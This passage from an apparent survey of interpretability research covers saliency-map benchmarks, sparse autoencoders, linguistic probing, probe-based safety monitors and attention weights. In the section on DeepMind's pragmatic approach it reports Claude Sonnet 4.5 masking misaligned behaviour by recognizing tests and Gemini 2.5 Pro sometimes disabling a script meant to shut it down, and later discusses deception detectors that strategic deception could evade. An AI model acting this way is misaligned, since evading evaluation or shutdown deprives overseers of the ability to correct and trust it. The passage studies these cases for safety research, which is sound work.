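Ghorbani and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the methods wrong. A gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so both maps may be correct if that sensitivity really changed between the inputs. In that case, the fragility is in the network. This is still a problem for a doctor using the maps to decide where to take a biopsy, because the maps for two scans that look the same could highlight different places.

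### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a saliency map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may also fall because the network saw nothing like these partly blank photographs in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this second effect can be large. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

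Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses this second kind of measurement. It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. The group tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections, and trained five networks for each setting.

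Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the input, did worse than a single map. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first squares the scores before averaging them and the second takes their variance, so both discard the sign of the scores. Been Kim, a co-author, had also worked on SmoothGrad.

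However, the maps describe the original network, not the new one. If the original network recognized a bird by its beak and the beak was removed because the maps highlighted it, the new network could learn to use the feathers and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and therefore removed different fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark favours blurry maps. One plausible reason is that a blurry map removes whole areas, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer what is missing. ROAR is good evidence that many maps don't identify the pixels that carry the most information about the label, but weaker evidence about which pixels a particular network uses.

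### Using maps to find bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and other colleagues planted known bugs in image classifiers to test whether even imperfect saliency maps could help people find them. The maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they did not reliably expose wrongly labelled training images. People asked to spot defective models relied mostly on the models' predictions rather than the maps.

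The background bug is an easier case because the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo's group tested whether explanations help users who don't know which misleading cue a network has learned. Saliency maps, concept activation methods and rankings of training examples were all ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not. Failure to detect unknown cues matters more for safety than a map's average quality, because the faults people most need to find are usually ones they haven't thought of.

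### What a score cannot tell the user

Many people take a positive attribution score to mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. In one study of cancer trials, researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such inferences are not valid in general.

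Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy *completeness* (the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline) and *linearity* (if features don't interact in a model, each feature gets the score it would get by itself). Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A case with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two networks:

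f(x) = x

g(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x)

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both scores must be 1. But increasing *x* slightly above 1 raises *f* and lowers *g*. The score depends on how far the output has risen from the baseline, while the user wants to know which way it will move next. The plain gradient, which is 1 for *f* and −2 for *g*, gives the correct direction for both.

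The theorem extends this to any number of features. Choose any score for a feature and any behaviour of the network near the input, and there is a network that has both. This only requires networks flexible enough to compute simple functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks are. If a user tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the scores alone, then in the worst case

rate of correct alarms ≤ rate of false alarms

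and a coin toss does as well as that.

The proof concerned a worst case that trained networks might not resemble, so the group trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested two tasks: telling whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and telling whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, such as credit applications. On images every method performed close to chance, but each feature there was a single pixel, which is a hard case and not what most people want to know about.

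Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question, then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, they estimate that for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the model is sensitive to them, with no false alarms. The theorem means that integrated gradients can't replace such an experiment, though the method can still correctly divide up a difference from a baseline.

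*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in four lines checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't be the same for both. This limit is a problem for anyone using a model to learn about the world, but less so for someone studying one network, who doesn't need the ranking to hold for another.

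### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Circuits researchers mostly avoided saliency maps, but their own tools can fail the same kind of test. Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by how well a language model can describe the entries in its dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the transformer having learned anything (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

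They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a version with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that no word looks the same twice

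The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries from each autoencoder, much as in OpenAI's method for neurons. It then received texts with certain tokens marked, and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry. The score is the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reproduced the activations with broadly similar accuracy for both versions. In the models where the group tried it, training the autoencoders on ten times as much text, or using a larger or smaller dictionary, didn't change the pattern. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower. This fits a 2023 finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that such scores could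 be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The dictionary entries suggest why the scores are so similar. In random versions of the largest model, one entry fired on the word "small" and another on "tasks". Such entries are easy to describe, and a random network can produce them because it gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector and doesn't erase the differences between words. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy networks that random layers make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

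To detect the difference that the scores miss, they measured how an entry's activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on the first token, and so on. An entry that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Some entries in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still had good descriptions, as one would expect of an abstract concept. The group calls entropy only a rough indicator of abstractness, since an entry that fires on unrelated words also scores high.

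They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They tested one family of models, mostly with one type of autoencoder and one model writing the descriptions. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. The objection that Binder's group raised about saliency maps also applies here, because a random network preserves much of its input and an autoencoder may describe that accurately. A high average score shouldn't be taken as evidence of learned computation, so a researcher who reports one should also report the score for a randomized copy of the same model.

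## Probing language models for linguistic and other information

Researchers in natural language processing encountered the problem of random networks years earlier, with a simpler tool than the sparse autoencoder. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that a small classifier, called a probe, could identify parts of speech from an untrained network almost as accurately as from a trained one. Probes were already a standard way to study language models, and much of the later work on them tries to establish what their accuracy means.

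To test whether a model represents parts of speech, a researcher takes these steps.

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Run the sentences through the model with its weights frozen, and record each word's activations in every layer. (If the weights could change, the model might rearrange its activations to suit the probe.)
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations of one layer.
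4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences.
5. Repeat this for the other layers and compare.

A linear probe scores each label using only a weighted sum of the activations. An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer, so it can also combine activations nonlinearly.

Alain and Bengio promoted linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with each layer. They called this an indirect consequence of the network's design, because its last layer is a linear classifier and training pushes the earlier layers to produce representations that suit it. A language model isn't trained to label parts of speech, so there is no similar reason to expect a probe for them to work best at the last layer.

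### Syntax trees as distances

Most probes predict one label at a time. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a model's activations contain the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the cats barks", "cats" links to "near", "near" to "dog" and "dog" to "barks". So "barks" is three links away from "cats", the word right next to it, but only one from "dog". A model with access to these distances could tell that the verb has to agree with "dog".

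The *structural probe* looks for a matrix B that turns the activations into new vectors whose squared distances match the number of links:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of words *i* and *j*, and the same B has to work for every sentence. Squared distances suit trees well. For example, if "barks" is at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "near" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (1, 1, 1), then the squared distance from "barks" to "cats" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as their distance in the tree.

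To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning linked all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as short as possible. They then counted how many links matched those in the human-annotated tree, ignoring direction.

| What the tree was built from | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before it uses any context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
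| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

(ELMo is a language model from 2018 that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT is a transformer.)

A similar probe for depth in the tree found the topmost word in 90.1% of sentences. B could compress BERT-large's 1,024 activations to 64 or 128 numbers without losing accuracy, so this information takes up only a small part of the activation space. Neither model was trained on syntax trees.

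The fairest baseline is the untrained network, and compared with it, BERT's training adds about 23 percentage points. It is less clear that the model stores syntax as distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more traditional parser that has equally few parameters. The parser did better in seven of nine languages, and by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected more powerful probes to beat theirs, which tests a deliberately strict hypothesis, but this parser was no more powerful in terms of parameter count.

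### The order of linguistic levels in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then dealt with meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes for eight linguistic tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

They first trained a probe on the word vectors at layer 0, which contain no context. They then trained another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on, recording how much each new layer improved the score. The average layer, weighted by these improvements, shows roughly where the model makes the answer available:

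expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + …) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

If the score is 60 at layer 0 and rises to 80, 85 and 90 over the next three layers, the improvements are 20, 5 and 5, and the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15) / 30 = 1.5. As a cross-check, they gave one probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and looked at which layers got the largest weights.

Both measures gave the traditional order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about syntax was mostly concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over many.

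Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. On later layers, after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organization, which is correct because Toronto here is a sports team.

The order is an average, and easy cases strongly affect it. In the dataset from which Tenney and colleagues picked ambiguous sentences to inspect, the probe labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly at layer 0, before the model had used any context. They warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

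### Random labels as a control

A probe's accuracy might come from its own training rather than the model's. The activations for "dog" usually identify the word, so a probe with enough parameters could memorize that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize by giving it labels that no language model could have learned. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. They then defined

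selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The results for ELMo's first layer show why this matters:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe gains 0.1 points on the real labels and over 20 on the random ones, so most of its extra capacity goes into memorizing. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, is the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help, while reducing the number of hidden neurons did.

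Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and researchers had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe uses this.

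A probe's accuracy on random labels depends on the language model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the model's weights are random.

### Measuring effort in bits

Restricting the probe or its training data reveals the difference between real and random labels, but the researcher has to choose the restriction. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that includes how hard the labels are for the probe to learn.

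Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.04 bits when *p* is 0.97. With 45 equally likely labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

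Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start. So Alice sends a small block of labels without one, both of them train a probe on this block, and she uses it to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

total length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block, using the probe trained so far)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from few examples, and the later blocks need shorter codes. Memorized labels don't help with new words, so random labels keep needing long codes for more of the blocks.

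Voita and Titov repeated the experiment of Hewitt and Liang with an MLP probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels need about 75% more bits. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, while the real labels needed fewer bits in all ten. The number of bits also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. On another dataset, accuracy at the first layer was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights, but the labels needed 192 kilobits with the trained version and 294 with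 the random one.

### Does BERT contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether probing makes sense at all. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R contain about the labels T, the natural quantity is their *mutual information*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Processing data can't add information, so BERT's activations can't contain more about syntax than the sentence does. They also contain no less, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of BERT.

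A probe can only underestimate the mutual information between a model's activations and a linguistic property, and a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer, and they asked why memorization should count against a probe when people also memorize words.

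Experiments on eleven languages compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. For grammatical dependencies, BERT's advantage was greatest in English, where fastText reduced the uncertainty from 4.48 bits to 1.00 and BERT reduced it to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is about 12% of the original uncertainty. Probes for parts of speech may therefore reveal little about how a model uses context, because most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur.

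The theoretical argument is correct, but few people who use probes care about the quantity it describes. An encrypted sentence also contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. The important question is whether a language model's later layers can easily use the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend studying ease of extraction, which Voita and Titov's measure partly captures. But the model may not use even easily extracted information, and no measure of a probe's performance can show whether it does.

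### Removing the information

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property, by erasing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. This extends ordinary ablation from a single component to whatever directions carry the property.

To erase one direction *v* of length 1 from the activations *h*, they subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

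new h = h − (h · v) v

With *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* · *v* is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6*v* from *h* leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along *v*. The group trained a linear probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

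Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was this high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
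| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions, so the final prediction step did not depend on it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing a property harmed predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

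In a separate test, the model had to fill in a hidden word. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech hurt its accuracy most on small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for words like "the" and "a", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. The model filled in "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence and "say" instead of "of" in another.

When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from earlier layers of BERT with the word visible, performance suffered most at layer 11 of 12, where it was 41 points lower than after erasing random directions. Tenney and colleagues, by contrast, had placed parts of speech early in the model. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment with a more precise erasure method and also found the largest drop at layer 11. With the word hidden, however, layer 3 was among the most important. The layer where a property matters most to a model's predictions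 can therefore differ from the layer where a probe finds it most easily, and can also depend on the task.

The row for grammatical dependencies in the table needs caution. The group erased 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and erasing random directions was almost as damaging. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with the original method and two more precise ones. Each cell gives word prediction after erasing the property, then after erasing random directions:

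| Method | Grammatical dependency | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (repeated probes) | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection erases only one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. Erasing the property with either mean projection or LEACE did more damage than the random controls in all three cases. BERT therefore uses grammatical dependencies to predict words, but erasing them lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 points, far less than the 87 in the original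 study.

All three methods erase only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered much of the information, scoring only 6 to 13 points lower. The model had presumably stored it in another form or recomputed it from the surrounding words.

### Othello and the choice of labels

Some of the most influential probes among circuits researchers came from work on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The group then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

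Linear probes were wrong on about 20% of squares and MLP probes on less than 2%. MLP probes did far worse on a randomly initialized version of the model, which suggests that their higher accuracy did not come from learning to reconstruct the board themselves, a concern after the work on control tasks. Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe indicated a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is good evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation.

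The model's representation of the board seemed not to be linear, which would have counted against the circuits researchers' claim that features are directions. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that this result came from the labels used to train the probes. Linear probes trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were almost perfect. The researchers could also change the model's moves by adding a direction to its activations.

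A little algebra shows why the original labels failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then the disc is black exactly when

m × t = 1

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if both *m* and *t* can be read perfectly from the activations. An MLP probe can compute the product. The model represented the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, which made sense because it had to predict moves for both sides. A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher chose different categories from the model's.

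### Probes that use only a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe spreads its weights over all the activations in a layer, so it gives little indication of which neurons hold the information. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to pick out the individual neurons that represent a concept. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues extended this with *sparse probing*, which restricts a probe to a fixed number *k* of neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 is nearly as accurate as one that uses the whole layer, a single neuron may represent the feature. If accuracy rises slowly as *k* grows, the feature is probably spread over many neurons.

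"Finding Neurons in a Haystack: Case Studies with Sparse Probing" (2023) tested over 100 features in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many features appeared to be represented by combinations of neurons, each of which also helped represent several unrelated features. This fits the superposition hypothesis. The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text.

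Sparse probing, like network dissection, searches for neurons that match a labelled concept. It shares a weakness with other probes, in that a neuron that predicts a feature may only correlate with it.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features seemed to be better inputs for sparse probes than neurons. If each feature represents one recognizable concept, a probe that uses only a few features should be easy to check and less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

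In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features improve probing on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions in which features from a good autoencoder should help: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on these features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, brought no consistent improvement.

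Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result that March. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on kinds of request not in the training data. A plain linear probe generalized better than sparse probes on autoencoder features. One likely reason is that an autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, so its features lack some information that a plain probe can use.

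These comparisons, like the detection results in AxBench, test how well a method detects a concept the researcher already has in mind and can illustrate with examples. They don't show how useful an autoencoder is to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### DeepMind's case for simple methods

Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and these results contributed to its decision to give them less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explained the team's new approach. The team was disappointed with progress in reverse-engineering networks, including its own, and had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It proposed to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It recommended that researchers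 start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

The argument rests partly on the team's own experience. For months, the team had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced activations with few features. Lower error looked like progress, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what it would allow people to do. The team thinks it learned far more from tests such as generalization to new kinds of data.

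Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't do better.

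DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers solved the problem without examining the model's activations, by stating in the prompt that the shutdown came first, after which the model always complied.

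There is good reason to doubt that research should always follow proxy tasks. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting, and if both have to compete on the same score, researchers may drop a method that was slowly revealing how the model works in favour of one that reveals nothing. DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, then try it. This standard is reasonable for a finished explanation but harder to meet early in an investigation.

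Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, is a partial counterexample. According to DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a precise goal before the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant character. DeepMind attributes this success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers could copy it.

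The team also accepts that a proxy can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

### Old criticisms of new detectors

Monitoring a model with a probe takes little extra computation, because the probe reuses activations that the model already computes. In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting attempts to misuse Gemini in cyberattacks, and reported that their findings had informed the probes in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic also monitored Claude Mythos Preview with a probe for test recognition, but did so to study the model rather than to screen users.

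Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, warn that newer linear probes and sparse autoencoders inherit many of the old criticisms of probing. When a probe is used as a detector, some of these criticisms matter less than they used to. Someone who wants to block harmful requests doesn't care how much of the detector's accuracy comes from the model's representations and how much from the probe's own training. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the most accurate probe therefore suits this purpose well, provided the probe is accurate on the inputs the detector will receive in use.

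A probe that memorizes which words go with which label will do well on test data that resemble its training data and badly elsewhere. A detector trained on requests about explosives, for example, might learn the vocabulary of explosives and miss a harmful request about something else. Kramár's group found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe for them. A score on random labels wouldn't reveal such a failure, so developers need to test probes on new kinds of input.

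A detector for harmful requests can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, because a request can be harmful whatever the model does with it. For a lying detector, use does matter, because the activations may represent that a text is *about* lying while the model itself is being honest. A detector trained on labelled examples from a story about a liar would confuse the two. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the direction it detects affects what the model says, for example by erasing that direction, as in amnesic probing, or by steering with it.

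A detector's negative result is also hard to interpret. Linear probes for black and white discs performed poorly on an Othello model that tracked the board almost perfectly, and BERT's later layers could recover parts of speech after Elazar and colleagues had erased this information. A model could represent deception in a form that a linear probe misses, or in categories that don't match its developers' labels.

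## Attention weights as explanations

A model produces attention weights with every prediction, so researchers can read them without collecting labels and training a probe. Each word gets one weight, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they look like a list of how much each word mattered. Many papers in natural language processing presented them that way, usually as a heat map over a sentence. In 2019 several groups tested whether these heat maps were faithful to what the models computed.

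### One weight per word, or a million

The models first in dispute were not transformers but recurrent classifiers, which work in four steps.

1. Turn each word into a vector.
2. Run a recurrent network over the text in both directions. This gives each word a new vector that can contain information about any other word. (The usual network was a BiLSTM, a bidirectional "long short-term memory".)
3. Compute a score *e* for each of these vectors and turn the scores into attention weights:

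weight of word t = exp(eₜ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …]

4. Average the vectors using these weights, and predict the label from the average.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Such a classifier produces one list of weights per text, whereas in a transformer every head in every layer produces a list for every token. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 100 tokens yields 144 × 100 × 100 = 1.44 million attention weights, and it is much less obvious which of them to present as an explanation.

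### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both properties on recurrent models for judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in medical records, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

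For the first property, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with *leave-one-out* scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes of the task.

| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no recurrent network |
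|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in medical records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two measures order just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, where chance would give half. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this could lower τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was considerably higher.

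The models in the last column use a simple layer that processes each word separately instead of a recurrent network, and their attention weights agree with the gradients much better. This suggests that the problem comes from the recurrent network, where the weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may also describe the rest of the review.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in the trained model. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01, meaning "negative", with both.

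Different attention weights can give the same score because the final layer's score is a weighted average of what each word's vector would score by itself. If three words would score 2, 2 and −1, then weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Such ties are common because the recurrent network spreads the same information over many words.

In every dataset, very different attention weights produced almost the same output for many texts. The main exception was medical records that the model had classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these records probably reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

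### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Then they checked whether the predicted class changed.

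Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, 84–90% of predictions stayed the same after either removal, even though most documents had no more than about ten sentences. One reason may be that several sentences in a document often support the same class.

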